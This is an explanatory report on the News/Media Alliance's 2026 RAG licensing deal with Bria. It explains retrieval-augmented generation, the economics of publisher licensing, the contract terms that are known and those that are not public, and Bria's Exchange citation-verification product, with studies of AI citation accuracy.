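# The News/Media Alliance's AI licensing deal with Bria

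## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and why do publishers want to be paid for it?

In March 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a US trade association representing around 2,200 news, magazine and digital publishers, agreed a licence with the AI company Bria. Members who sign it let Bria's software use their articles to answer questions for business customers, and Bria shares half of the revenue among them according to use. The product uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an AI system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to use in its answer.

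The Alliance is a nonprofit based near Washington, D.C. Its members range from the largest newspaper groups to "hyperlocal" outlets, which may cover a single town, and it merged with the magazine publishers' association in 2022, according to its *About Us* page. Much of its work is lobbying, and its fact sheet (News/Media Alliance, 2025) lists AI and copyright alongside older concerns such as postal rates and tax. It also does research for its members, and its affiliate, the American Press Institute, supports local newsrooms. According to Digiday's *News/Media Alliance signs AI licensing deal to unlock recurring RAG revenue*, Bria is an AI company that launched its first models in 2023, using licensed pictures from stock-image firms, and the deal is its first venture into news.

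### How a RAG system answers a question

A language model on its own works from its parameters, the numbers set during training. These hold no information about later events, and a model that lacks a fact will often produce a plausible false one. RAG supplies text containing the missing information along with the question. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026) explains that the system can then use current knowledge without retraining the model.

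The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, nearly all of whom then worked at Facebook's AI research laboratory. Their system answered questions using a copy of Wikipedia. Language models have improved greatly since, but the basic steps remain the same, as an example shows. Suppose a state has just capped the fees on small-business loans and a local newspaper has run three stories about the cap. A compliance officer at a bank asks the bank's internal AI assistant when the cap takes effect and whether it covers existing loans.

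Most of the work happens before she asks. Software first splits every article in the collection into short passages. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Short passages make sense because a question usually concerns a paragraph or two, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. But splitting can separate a passage that begins "the rule also exempts" from the sentence that named the rule.

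A second piece of software, the encoder, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers also called an embedding. The encoder is trained to give similar vectors to texts on the same subject, even when they share few words, so "fee cap" and "limit on charges" should have similar vectors. The vectors go into an index, usually with a record of the article and publisher each passage came from.

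When the officer types her question, the encoder turns that into a vector too, and the system looks for the passages whose vectors match it best. Lewis and colleagues measured the match by the inner product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. Writing q(x) for the vector of question x and d(z) for the vector of passage z, their retriever gives each passage a probability

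p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) ).

In a made-up example with vectors of only two numbers, the question is (1, 2), the newspaper's paragraph on the starting date is also (1, 2), and a paragraph from the same paper about mortgage rates is (2, 0). The first paragraph scores 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 and the second scores 1×2 + 2×0 = 2. The difference of 3 makes the first about twenty times as probable as the second, since exp(3) is roughly 20. The system keeps only the few highest-scoring passages (Lewis and colleagues trained theirs with five or ten).

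It then puts those passages and the question in the prompt, which is the text the language model receives. The 2020 system joined the two end to end. Commercial systems commonly also label each passage with its source and instruct the model to cite what it uses. The officer might read that the cap begins on 1 July and does not affect existing loans, with links to two of the newspaper's three stories.

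Early results showed why the method caught on. Lewis and colleagues had people compare 452 pairs of machine-written quiz questions, one from a RAG model and one from a similar model without retrieval. People found the RAG version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other in 7.1%. The researchers also showed that they could update what the system knew by replacing the index without changing the model. For news, this is the most important property, because a story added to the index tonight can support an answer tomorrow morning.

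A citation still doesn't prove where an answer came from, because the model also uses its parameters as it writes. On one standard set of questions, when none of the passages it had fetched contained the right answer, the 2020 system still gave that answer 11.8% of the time. Paying publishers by contribution therefore requires separating what came from the passages from what the model could have written without them.

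By 2026, RAG systems had also moved beyond a single search. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the older design as "retrieve once, then generate" and consider it brittle because it depends on a first query that is often badly specified. In newer systems, which they call agentic RAG, the language model runs the search itself. It issues a query, examines the results, and chooses whether to search again, use another tool or stop and write. At the bank, the first search might find a story mentioning an exemption for small lenders. The agent would then look for the size threshold, and after that for any guidance from the state regulator. Each later query serves an intermediate need that arose during the search, and *ITER* (2026) uses this observation as the basis for designing better retrievers. Embeddings have also become less central, because agents tend to write keyword-like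 queries. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) cites work in which good keyword search was competitive with embedding search for such queries.

An agent can now draw on many more articles from publishers to answer one question. But it may use some of them only to decide what to search for next, in which case no sentence in the final answer can be traced back to them.

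### Training and retrieval copy different things

Publishers' work can enter an AI system much earlier, through training. A developer gathers a large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters so that its output comes closer to the examples. The developer copies the text while assembling and using this dataset. AI companies told the U.S. Copyright Office that no copy remains in the finished model, while publishers pointed to models that reproduced text almost word for word. According to the Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training Report*, whether a model contains copies depends on whether it has memorised substantial parts of a given work.

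Retrieval involves copying articles again, after any copying done for training. The Copyright Office describes two common methods. In one, the developer copies material into a database in advance, and the system draws on it when a user asks a question. In the other, the system fetches material from an outside source, such as a search engine or a particular website, when the question arrives. Both methods involve reproduction, although a copy fetched on the spot may be short-lived unless the chat system saves it in the conversation history.

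For payment, the important difference between training and retrieval is that each retrieval can be recorded. Training makes an enormous number of small, overlapping adjustments to a model, and when the model later answers a banker's question, no ordinary log shows which newspapers helped shape the reply. When a RAG system fetches a passage, software can record the passage, the time and the customer. Bria builds its appeal to publishers on this contrast. Its *From the content AI takes* (2026), an overview for Alliance members, describes articles as a live layer that the system consults at inference time, when a finished model produces an answer, and promises that "Every use is logged." That is a seller's description of its own product, but any RAG operator can keep such records. A log of what the system fetched doesn't automatically show how much each passage mattered to the answer, though.

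Training and retrieval therefore suit different pricing. After a training run, the developer already has what it wanted, the publisher cannot take it back, and there is no obvious unit of use to count, so a sum agreed in advance is the natural arrangement. With retrieval, the developer needs continued access to the archive and to new stories. The publisher can withdraw that access, and it can charge for each use. The two parties could still agree on a flat annual fee for retrieval, but charging per use is attractive for news, since much of the value of the story about the fee cap comes from its being newer than the model.

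Demand also seems to be shifting from training to RAG. Digiday reported figures from TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI bots for access, showing that crawling for training fell by around 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits by RAG bots rose by around 33%. TollBit has a commercial interest in that trend, and its figures don't measure how much the visits were worth.

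Some observers think retrieval shouldn't be priced separately at all. The Brookings commentary *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) argues that retrieval would be useless without a model that had learned to write from publishers' work. On this view, a publisher who sells only retrieval is giving away the training for free. That is a reasonable complaint about the total publishers receive, but it doesn't show that they should refuse money for retrieval in the meantime, provided the contract leaves their claims over training intact. The commentary warns that some publishers may accept today's terms as final and lose larger claims that courts have yet to decide.

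### Answers that replace visits

Losing visitors is a more immediate grievance for publishers than training. Most of their online income depends on people coming to their sites, where they see advertisements and sometimes subscribe. Search engines copied a little of each page and sent readers back to the site. Doug Leeds, who co-founded a collective licensing organisation for websites, described this exchange to the Reuters Institute as the internet's "implied contract". An answer that already includes the fee cap's starting date gives the reader little reason to click.

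Evidence from Google's AI summaries suggests that few people click through to the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) followed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary, against 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. The study was observational, so the summaries may not account for the whole gap. They appeared more often for long searches and for questions, which may have drawn fewer clicks anyway.

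Search traffic has nonetheless fallen steeply, and small publishers have lost the most. Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of websites, found that referrals from search engines fell by 60% over two years at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, and by 22% at sites with more than 100,000, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Total page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell only 6% between 2024 and 2025, because readers also arrive directly, by email and through apps. Axios considers a drop of that size normal for a year without major elections. The decline in search has since quickened. Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Chartbeat figures reported in Abu-Fadel's *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (2026).

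The argument about lost traffic applies less well to the bank's compliance officer than to someone searching Google at home. She may never have visited the local paper's website, in which case the assistant hasn't reduced the paper's traffic, though it may have made her department less likely to subscribe. For business systems like this one, the case for payment depends less on lost traffic than on the argument that the bank gets something useful from reporting the newspaper paid for.

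### Why small publishers rarely get their own deals

Large publishers can make that argument to AI companies directly, but most others have no one to make it to. Madhav Chinnappa, a media consultant who spent more than a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign about one publisher per country, usually the largest. Brookings describes local newspapers, regional broadcasters and non-English outlets as "effectively absent" from the licensing market.

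The lawyers and meetings needed to agree a contract cost roughly the same whether the archive holds four thousand articles or four million, so for a small archive they can easily exceed what the licence would bring in. Small publishers also have less leverage, because an AI company can easily do without any one local paper, whereas a national title has a name that customers recognise and enough money to sue. Small publishers also bargain without knowing the going rate, because the big deals are confidential. David Buttle, a consultant who formerly worked for the Financial Times, told the Reuters Institute that the news industry is fragmented and is negotiating with "a handful of players with endless resources".

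Yet the local paper may be the only outlet that covered the fee cap properly. Questions that depend on its reporting come up too seldom to justify a negotiation, but questions that depend on *some* local paper must come up all the time. This is the economic case for collective licensing, which means offering many owners' works through one organisation or on one set of terms. The Alliance, which its president, Danielle Coffey, described to Digiday as "the bridge", takes the second approach. The News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing Program* page explains that it works out a standard agreement, and each member that wants to take part then contracts with the AI company directly.

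A standard agreement does much more to reduce the cost of contracting than to give publishers leverage. A paper with two reporters and no lawyer can sign the same document as a national chain, and the buyer negotiates only once. But each member still decides for itself whether to join, so the Alliance cannot threaten to withhold all 2,200 publishers' work at once. Bria is also not one of the companies whose search pages and chatbots have been keeping readers away from publishers' sites.

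## What did the News/Media Alliance and Bria agree?

The Alliance announced the deal on 23 March 2026. The standard contract is confidential, so outsiders know about it only from the Alliance's public pages, Bria's marketing, and interviews that Danielle Coffey and Vered Horesh, Bria's chief AI strategy officer, gave to Digiday.

Coffey's case for the deal starts from the fact that most members now receive no payment. In the News/Media Alliance's press release, she called AI companies' unpaid use of articles "devastating for our industry" and offered the licence as a responsible alternative. She told Digiday that collective deals appeal because of their "sheer practicality", since both sides avoid a long series of meetings. She also thinks a healthy market can develop through many two-party agreements while the courts decide what AI companies owe. Matt Prohaska, a consultant whose firm helps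 to build publisher collectives, told Digiday that pooling publishers' work gets more attention from technology companies.

Horesh described the deal as a natural step for a company that already traces AI-generated images back to licensed pictures. The Alliance was inviting its members to license their articles for a product that Bria was still developing.

### The terms on record

Only the publisher and Bria are parties to the contract, although Coffey called the arrangement "a triangular relationship". A publisher that suspected an underpayment would therefore presumably have to pursue Bria on its own. The News/Media Alliance states on its sign-up page that it receives no fees or compensation from publishers' revenue.

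The licence covers text only, for use in Bria's RAG product. Horesh gave Digiday two examples: a financial assistant that cites an article while summarising market conditions, and a legal chatbot that brings up news coverage of a regulatory change as supporting evidence.

Bria may also sublicense the system to its enterprise customers as a white-label product, which they can offer under their own names. For example, a software firm could build the system into a compliance assistant and sell it to fifty banks under its own brand. The local newspaper that covered the cap on small-business loan fees would then have a contract with Bria but not with the software firm, and it might not know which banks were using its reporting.

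In return, publishers receive "50% of all revenues for use of their content", as the News/Media Alliance put it on its licensing page in June 2026. Bria divides that money using its attribution technology, which estimates how much each source contributed to an answer. On the simplest reading, if customers paid Bria $10,000 in a month, publishers would share $5,000, and a newspaper with an attribution share of 2% would receive $100. The 50% share does not guarantee publishers a particular dollar amount, because the total depends on Bria's sales.

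Digiday reported that the licence is non-exclusive, so a newspaper could sell the same articles to one of Bria's competitors. On its licensing page, the Alliance tells members only that they can make direct agreements with AI companies without opting into the Alliance's licences. Read literally, that leaves open whether a member can do both, but Bria's overview for members describes the licence as an addition to direct deals, not a replacement for them.

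Members may not share an agreement with any third party unless that agreement allows it. The Alliance's page mentions no exception for a publisher's own lawyer. Commercial contracts usually include one, and this one may too, but a small paper should check before showing the contract to a lawyer. The arrangement is still less secretive than large publishers' private deals, because every Alliance member can ask to read the contract and see what Bria is offering the others. The Alliance offers the full text only to members, and a publisher must join before it can sign.

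### How a member joins and leaves

To look into the offer, the editor of that local newspaper, an Alliance member, would fill in a request form, which doesn't commit the paper to anything. If the paper is eligible, the Alliance sends a confirmation email with details about taking part. Membership is the only eligibility condition the Alliance has made public.

She can then see a summary of the key terms and the authorisation form that the paper would have to sign. The complete contract, which the Alliance calls the long-form agreements, is available on request. She ought to request it, because the paper joins by signing the form but appears to be bound by the complete contract, whose text the Alliance describes as final.

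If the editor dislikes a clause, she can't negotiate it. She can sign anyway or stay out, perhaps choosing the Alliance's similar licence with ProRata, another AI company.

A publisher can choose which content to license, according to Digiday. A local paper, for example, might offer five years of local business and court reporting but hold back news agency stories, which it usually has no right to license to others. Neither the Alliance nor Bria has publicly explained how publishers select content or how the articles reach Bria.

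Bria promises that once AI systems begin using the articles, it will report which stories they cite, how often and in which industries. It says publishers can use these figures as leverage in other negotiations. For example, a publisher that knows banks keep relying on its court reports would have a much better idea of what to charge for them. But publishers could use the figures as leverage only if the contract lets them show the figures to other buyers.

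If the results disappoint, Bria writes that a publisher can adjust or withdraw its participation. It gives no notice period and describes no procedure.

### Promises in Bria's sales material

Several of these assurances come from Bria's March 2026 overview for members, which carries both organisations' names but is on a general web host rather than either organisation's site. The Alliance's public pages support only some of the overview's promises. Because the overview is sales material, a publisher would be unwise to rely on any promise in it that the contract doesn't repeat.

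| Bria's promise to members | On the Alliance's public pages |
|---|---|
| Every member has the same commercial terms | Yes: one final agreement that members cannot alter |
| Payment depends on use | Yes, with the figure of 50% |
| Members remain free to make other deals | In part: direct deals are open to members that have not opted in |
| The publisher chooses which content to license | No mention, though Digiday reported it |
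| The publisher chooses the permitted uses | No mention |
| The publisher can exclude particular customers or industries | No mention |
| The publisher can withdraw | No mention beyond the statement that joining is voluntary |
| Bria reports how AI systems use each publisher's stories | No mention |
| End users never get direct access to the articles | No mention |

There is a little more support for the claim about withdrawal. Bria's *Text Partnerships* page, to which the Alliance's press release directs readers, lists among the benefits for publishers that terms "can be updated or revoked". Bria has therefore made the promise in two places, but this doesn't show what the contract provides.

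Bria's overview offers both "publisher-defined terms" and "identical terms" for every member, which probably refer to different things. All members would sign the same legal text at the same price, and each would then choose from the same set of options on content, uses and customers. This would explain how publishers could define terms even though the Alliance says nobody can alter the agreement. It also fits Bria's remark that software enforces publishers' access policies.

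If the contract includes those options, Bria would breach it by ignoring a publisher's exclusions. If they are only settings in Bria's software, Bria might be free to change or remove them, and a publisher that noticed this before signing could not add a clause to guarantee them.

White-label sales make the exclusions harder to apply. Suppose the local newspaper already sells the bank a group subscription and excludes the bank as a customer to protect that income. The bank then buys its compliance assistant from the software firm. Bria's customer is the software firm, so the exclusion works only if Bria can tell which of the firm's users belong to the bank. This may be possible, because Bria's *Verification Infrastructure for Enterprise AI* advertises a log that records the AI system and the user behind every query. Whether Bria requires resellers to identify their clients is not public.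 Without such a requirement, it is hard to rely on Bria's assurance that the licence won't eat into publishers' existing business subscriptions.

Bria also contrasts its payments with "revenue-share" models because, it says, it pays for each article's measured contribution. The Alliance calls the same arrangement a revenue share system, which is the better description because Bria uses the measurements to divide a pool whose size depends on its sales. If Bria halved its prices next month and the newspaper's stories supported the same number of answers, the newspaper would earn half as much.

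Members cannot change the wording of this contract, but Bria tells them that "the terms are being set now" and that publishers who join early help to define what is fair. That may be true of the market as a whole, where early contracts can become models for later ones.

### Terms that are not public

Coffey declined to give Digiday specifics but described the terms as "very fair". Her opinion carries some weight because she knows the contract and has good reason to want good terms for her members. But she is also promoting a deal her own organisation negotiated, and outsiders cannot check her description without seeing the contract.

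The largest gap is the definition of "revenues". Suppose fifty banks together pay the software firm $100,000 a year for its compliance assistant, and the firm pays Bria $20,000 of that. Half of Bria's revenue is $10,000, or a tenth of what the banks spent. If the contract lets Bria first deduct, say, $8,000 in computing costs, publishers would share $6,000. If it also treats half of the remaining $12,000 as payment for Bria's software rather than for content, they would share $3,000. Someone could describe each of these results as a 50% split. The phrase "all revenues" suggests that Bria makes no deductions, but it comes from a web page, and the contract may define revenues differently.

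There is also no public sign of a minimum payment. A guaranteed minimum is unlikely because Bria charges customers for the content they use, with no upfront fee or subscription, and tells publishers that their pay won't come from flat fees. A publisher whose articles nobody used in a given quarter would probably earn nothing, even if it kept them available. The Alliance calls the income "recurring" without giving payment dates.

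Audit rights matter here because Bria calculates how much it owes, using proprietary technology. Royalty contracts often let the licensor send an accountant to inspect the licensee's books. For this deal, the accountant would need to see usage logs and attribution results as well as sales figures. It is not known whether members have any such right.

The contract's length is not public either, nor is whether it renews automatically or what happens if another company buys Bria. The Alliance's statement that the agreement cannot be altered applies to members deciding whether to sign, and doesn't settle whether Bria could later change the terms by giving notice.

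Liability could matter more to a small paper than any of the payment terms. An AI system might repeat a libel from one of its articles, or text that belongs to someone else, to thousands of users. In the press release, Bria advertises "full IP indemnity" for its image-generation platform, a promise to cover customers' losses if someone sues them over intellectual property. Bria does not say there whether the promise extends to news. If it does, Bria may want publishers to guarantee that they own what they license and to bear some of the cost when they are wrong, and a paper earning $100 a month should want a firm limit on that cost.

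It is also unclear whether the licence allows training. The Alliance describes a licence for a RAG product, and Bria's overview contrasts retrieval with copying articles once to train a model, but neither description rules out training. Bria's *Text Partnerships* offers its attribution service for model training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as well as for retrieval, so the company sees a business in licensing text for training. Its customers might also want to train on the articles, since Horesh told Digiday that they include developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. A developer that received thousands of retrieved passages could save them and train on them later. To prevent this, the licence would have to restrict Bria's customers as well as Bria.

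A publisher that withdraws can stop future retrieval more easily than it can recover what Bria and its customers have already stored. Bria might hold the articles, passages cut from them and vectors computed from them. A customer might hold saved answers and exported logs, which a bank may have to keep for its regulator. A well-drafted contract would cover each of these separately and set a deadline for deletion. No public document explains what this contract requires.

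It is also unclear how much of an article an answer may reproduce. Bria assures publishers that end users never get direct access to their content and that nobody can download it without restriction. An answer could meet both conditions and still quote half of a story, leaving the reader little reason to look up the rest.

### How many publishers have joined

Around 2,200 organisations were eligible to sign when the Alliance announced the deal. The number that have signed is not public, and neither the Alliance nor Bria names a participating publisher in its announcements or product pages. Bria's marketing makes it easy to confuse eligible organisations with those that have signed. Bria places the figure of 2,200 beside the description of the partnership on its product page. In the overview, it tells members that it is building at scale from the first day, "not publisher by publisher", although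 each member must sign its own contract to join.

Recruitment was still under way on 16 July, nearly four months after the announcement, when Bria held office hours for News/Media Alliance members. The Alliance's summary of the event lists an overview, "potential use case examples" and answers to questions about opting in. ProRata announced in June 2025 that it had signed more than 500 publications, but Bria has not published a total. Its silence could mean that few publishers have joined, though the company also says little about its customers. Bria and the Alliance declined to name any customers to Digiday, explaining that many of their systems were still in development and that clients prefer not to reveal their sources.

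In August 2026 the Alliance, the Association of American Publishers (2026) and a trade body for scientific publishers filed a brief in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, a copyright case about AI training. They cite the Alliance's 23 March press release on the Bria deal, along with many other deals, as evidence that a working market for AI licences already exists. The brief includes no figures for how many publishers have signed with Bria or what Bria has paid them.

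## What is Bria, and what does it sell to companies?

Bria is an Israeli company that sells image-generation software to businesses. It is also developing Bria Exchange, a service that supplies other companies' AI systems with licensed text and scores how well that text supports the systems' answers. Alliance members would apparently earn money through Exchange, but nearly all of Bria's business so far has been in images.

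### A business built on licensed pictures

Yair Adato, who has a doctorate in computer vision, founded Bria in 2020. In *Bria*, an interview with Pulse 2.0, he recalls thinking that generative AI would turn into either "the next Napster" or "the next Spotify". Napster let people swap music files without paying for them, while Spotify pays rights holders from its streaming income. Adato wanted to build the second kind of business for images. Vered Horesh had been thinking about the same problem from the legal side.

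Getty Images, Alamy and Envato were among the stock libraries that supplied pictures for Bria's first models, released in September 2023. Bria split revenue from its image tools equally with the pictures' owners, according to Digiday's *Startup debuts new AI models trained on Getty Images and other content*. Alliance members are now being offered the same 50% share. Getty had bought a minority stake in Bria in autumn 2022. Getty didn't disclose the price, but its accounts for that quarter listed $2 million for a minority investment.

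Bria raised $24 million in early 2024 and $40 million in March 2025, bringing its total funding to $65 million, according to CTech's *Bria secures $40 million Series B to scale licensed AI content platform*. Its plan to move into text dates from the second round, when Intel Capital's *Bria Secures $40M in Series B to Drive Fair Gen AI Usage* (2025) listed music, video and text as the next uses for Bria's attribution technology. In September 2025, Bria (2025) announced a further investment of undisclosed size, so the total is above $65 million. The Alliance deal followed six months later.

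Bria has customers for its image technology. Adato told Pulse 2.0 that it generates and edits pictures for users of Getty Images and iStock, runs editing tools at Envato, and powered an award-winning advertising campaign for the supermarket chain Lidl. He also said that annual recurring revenue had grown by more than 300% in a year, but without a starting figure, the increase could be from $250,000 to $1 million or from $5 million to $20 million.

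Getty is therefore a supplier, an investor and a customer, and Envato is both a supplier and a customer. Many of Bria's image suppliers offer its models to their own users under "preferred commercial arrangements", according to Bria's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which EU law requires. A stock library may find this worthwhile even if the royalties are small, because it gets image tools to sell. A local newspaper that joins the Alliance deal can expect only royalties and whatever it learns from the usage reports.

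Bria advertises its models as trained on "100% licensed data". Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that certifies AI companies that license their training material, has certified Bria, according to Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*. The EU disclosures put the training set at 479 million licensed images. But they also show that Bria builds its models around some components from other developers, and that it doesn't vouch for the data those components were trained on. In Bria 3.2, for example, a Google model trained on text crawled from the web interprets the user's prompt.

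This qualification matters little to photographers, whose pictures Bria did license. It matters more to news publishers, because Exchange works with whichever language model the customer has chosen, and that model may well have been trained on unlicensed news articles. Exchange gives the customer permission to use the articles it retrieves, but that permission doesn't cover any articles used to train the model.

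### What Bria has paid image owners

Bria has not published the total it has paid image owners. In the News/Media Alliance's press release announcing the deal, Bria said its attribution system had distributed revenue to content partners for over two years. The August 2026 disclosures also describe recurring payments but give no amount.

The stock library Alamy told photographers in *Ethical AI Image Initiative* that they would receive a share once companies began using the generated images commercially. Envato, another library, told its contributors that the money would appear under "Other Royalties" on their monthly statements, but that it couldn't say when. Photographers were therefore signed up, through their libraries, to a scheme with no stated rate or start date for payments. Both notices date from early in the programme, so they aren't evidence that the money failed to arrive. Alliance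 members, by contrast, know their percentage and deal with Bria directly, so no library takes a cut first.

In a 2023 demonstration for a Digiday reporter, Adato typed "ocean sun" into the system, and it listed 621 pictures whose owners would earn something from the resulting image. "Blue rose" narrowed the list to 100. If a customer paid ten cents for the ocean image and Bria divided half of that equally among the 621 pictures, each would earn about eight thousandths of a cent. Customers would have to buy more than 12,000 such images for a photographer with one picture on the list to earn a dollar. An answer to a question about a state's cap on loan fees might draw on only three articles, so each article's share would be much larger.

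Bria's statements about competition between suppliers are harder to reconcile. It tells image owners that "catalog growth doesn't dilute earnings", since payment depends on a work's influence on the output. Yet it also says that contributors share the revenue from widely used themes, and in its copyright policy, published with the EU disclosures, it mentions avoiding data that "would only dilute the attribution to existing partners". The policy is more plausible, because if a new supplier adds a million pictures of red roses, the owners of the existing ones will probably earn less per picture. News publishers have the same problem when a dozen papers cover the same court ruling.

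### How Bria Exchange handles a query

Customers can connect their AI systems to Exchange through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, or through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for giving language models access to outside tools. Bria says setup usually takes less than a day and doesn't require retraining the customer's model.

When the bank's compliance officer asks about the fee cap, her assistant sends the query to Exchange, which searches the licensed articles for evidence. Exchange then sends back the scores, a decision on whether the answer is fit to use, citations and a log entry.

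Bria hasn't made clear whether the language model writes its answer before or after Exchange finds articles. In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system retrieves articles first and the model writes from them. But the model could instead draft an answer from whatever it already has, and Exchange could then look for articles that confirm the draft. Bria's description of a "verification and grounding layer" fits both. In either case, Exchange needs access to the claims in the answer before it can score them.

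What publishers earn could depend on whether an article arrives before or after the model writes its answer. An article that arrives before may supply the starting date of the cap. One that Exchange finds afterwards only confirms a date the model already had, perhaps from training on the same newspaper. That confirmation is valuable to the bank, but a formula that paid for influence on the wording would give the newspaper nothing for it.

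The decision is either "pass", which lets the answer through, "review", which flags it for a person, or "block", which stops it. Customers set the thresholds, so a bank could be strict about answers on regulation and relaxed about a summary of the morning's business news. The thresholds are most useful where software acts without a person checking it. If the assistant automatically emails rule changes to branch managers, the bank could have it send only the answers that pass.

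Each machine-readable citation gives the name of the source, the publication date, the rights status and a relevance score. The log entry records who made the query and when, the sources used, the scores and the decision. If a regulator asks next year why the bank told its branches that existing loans were unaffected, the compliance department can find the answer and the article behind it. It makes sense to sell this to banks, hospitals and law firms, which often have to justify decisions long after making them.

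Customers pay by use, but Bria has not published a price or the unit it charges for. The unit might be a query, an article retrieved or an article cited. If the price per article were the same, an agent that reads fifteen articles and cites three would cost five times as much when charged per article retrieved as when charged per article cited. It is also unclear whether the bank pays for an answer that Exchange blocks, since Exchange has used the newspaper's article to block it but nobody at the bank sees the answer.

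Adato has described pricing for images that depends on the buyer. He told Pulse 2.0 that a film studio could license a famous character for $50 to a social media marketer, $500 to a merchandise designer and $5,000 to a film production team. The Alliance deal instead has uniform terms, so a newspaper with the only good coverage of a state's banking regulator apparently can't charge banks more for it.

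### What the three scores measure

Bria defines its scores briefly. The Verification Score measures the "overall defensibility" of an answer. The Evidence Coverage Ratio is the percentage of the answer's individual factual statements that the evidence supports. The Source Confidence Index rates the authority of the sources. The Verification Score presumably combines the other two, but Bria hasn't published a formula for it or a method for rating authority.

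Only the coverage ratio is defined precisely enough to work through. Suppose the assistant gives the compliance officer an answer with these five claims:

| Claim in the answer | Evidence in the licensed articles |
|---|---|
| The cap takes effect on 1 July | Supported |
| It does not cover existing loans | Supported |
| It applies to loans of up to $250,000 | Supported |
| Lenders making fewer than 50 such loans a year are exempt | Supported |
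| Each breach carries a fine of $5,000 | None found |

The coverage ratio is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. If the bank has set Exchange to hold answers below 90% for human review, Exchange holds this one, and someone looks up the fine in the statute.

A fixed percentage is stricter with short answers than with long ones. In an answer with five claims, a single unsupported claim lowers the score to 80% and triggers a review. An answer with twenty claims could contain two unsupported ones, score exactly 90% and pass. The score also depends on how the software divides the text. If it counted the first two of the five claims as one because they came in the same sentence, three out of four claims would be supported and the score would be 75%.

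The software can also misjudge whether an article supports a claim. If it is right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it judges all five claims correctly is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Nearly a quarter of such answers would then contain at least one misjudged claim.

Even a perfect checker would pass on errors in news articles. If the reporter misread the bill and the cap actually takes effect on 1 October, the checker would count the claim about 1 July as supported, and the bank would start applying the rule three months early. The Source Confidence Index probably wouldn't help, since the newspaper may have an excellent reputation and usually deserve it. A second article would help only if its author had read the bill rather than repeating the first story. The same problem arises if the legislature postponed the date after the story appeared, though the publication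 date in the citation would then give an attentive reader a reason to check.

The coverage ratio also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. If the assistant had omitted the exemption and the fine, all three remaining claims would have been supported and the ratio would have been 100%. The answer would have passed, but a small lender reading it would have wrongly concluded that the cap applied to it. A developer who tuned an assistant for high scores might well end up with one that says very little.

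A low ratio also does not mean that an answer is wrong. The $5,000 fine may be in the statute but not in the newspaper. The ratio therefore depends partly on how much material Bria has licensed. If few local papers sign up, correct answers about local matters will often score low, and customers will have to send them to staff or lower the threshold.

The Source Confidence Index could put small publishers at a disadvantage. If it gives well-known publications higher scores, and customers set a minimum score, answers that rely on a regional paper will more often be blocked or held for review. This could happen even if the payment formula treats publishers equally, as it may: Bria tells Alliance members that a regional paper with authoritative reporting "earns on the same basis as a national masthead".

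### How often AI citations support the claims beside them

Bria is right that there is a problem to solve. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026), a study by researchers at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, tested 14 language models on 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with citations. A program then split the reports into sentences and fetched the page each one cited. The researchers checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the specific facts. A second language model made the last two judgements, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts on the facts to calibrate it.

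For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic. The pages supported the facts much less often, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models weren't reliably better, as GPT-5.4 scored 48% and GPT-5.2 scored 59%.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models mix up facts when combining many sources. If so, the agents that companies now use for long research tasks need more checking than a simple question-and-answer system does.

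These figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The test counted a claim as unsupported even if the judge was only uncertain. It also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though the model may have meant it only for the last one. And the questions required combining many sources, whereas the compliance officer's could be answered from one or two articles. Still, other tests have also found that AI citations are often inaccurate. *DeepTRACE* (August 2025) put the citation accuracy of AI search engines at between 40% and 68%.

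A bank that has to document its decisions can't do much with a correct answer if the cited source doesn't contain it. The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI summaries with 4,326 searches based on short factual questions with known answers, according to Search Engine Land. Between October and February, as Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of correct summaries rose from 85% to 91%. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose over that period, from 37% to 56%.

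Licensing articles would not by itself fix this. Most of the failures in the PwC study involved pages that opened and covered the right subject but didn't contain the fact in question, and a licensed article can fail the same way. The useful part of Exchange, if it works, is the check on each claim. Bria has published no test of that check, such as a comparison of its scores with the judgments of people who read the same articles. A company considering Exchange should probably run a test like this on a few hundred answers from its own business before letting the software approve anything automatically.

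### Is Exchange on sale yet?

Exchange was still at an early stage when Bria last described it publicly. The March 2026 press release mentions an unnamed product "in development" based on publishers' content. The Exchange page links to that press release, so the product is almost certainly Exchange. By June 2026 Bria was inviting companies to request early access and signing up "design partners", customers that try an unfinished product and help to shape it. On the same page, Bria invites readers to join "enterprise teams using Bria Exchange" but doesn't name any.

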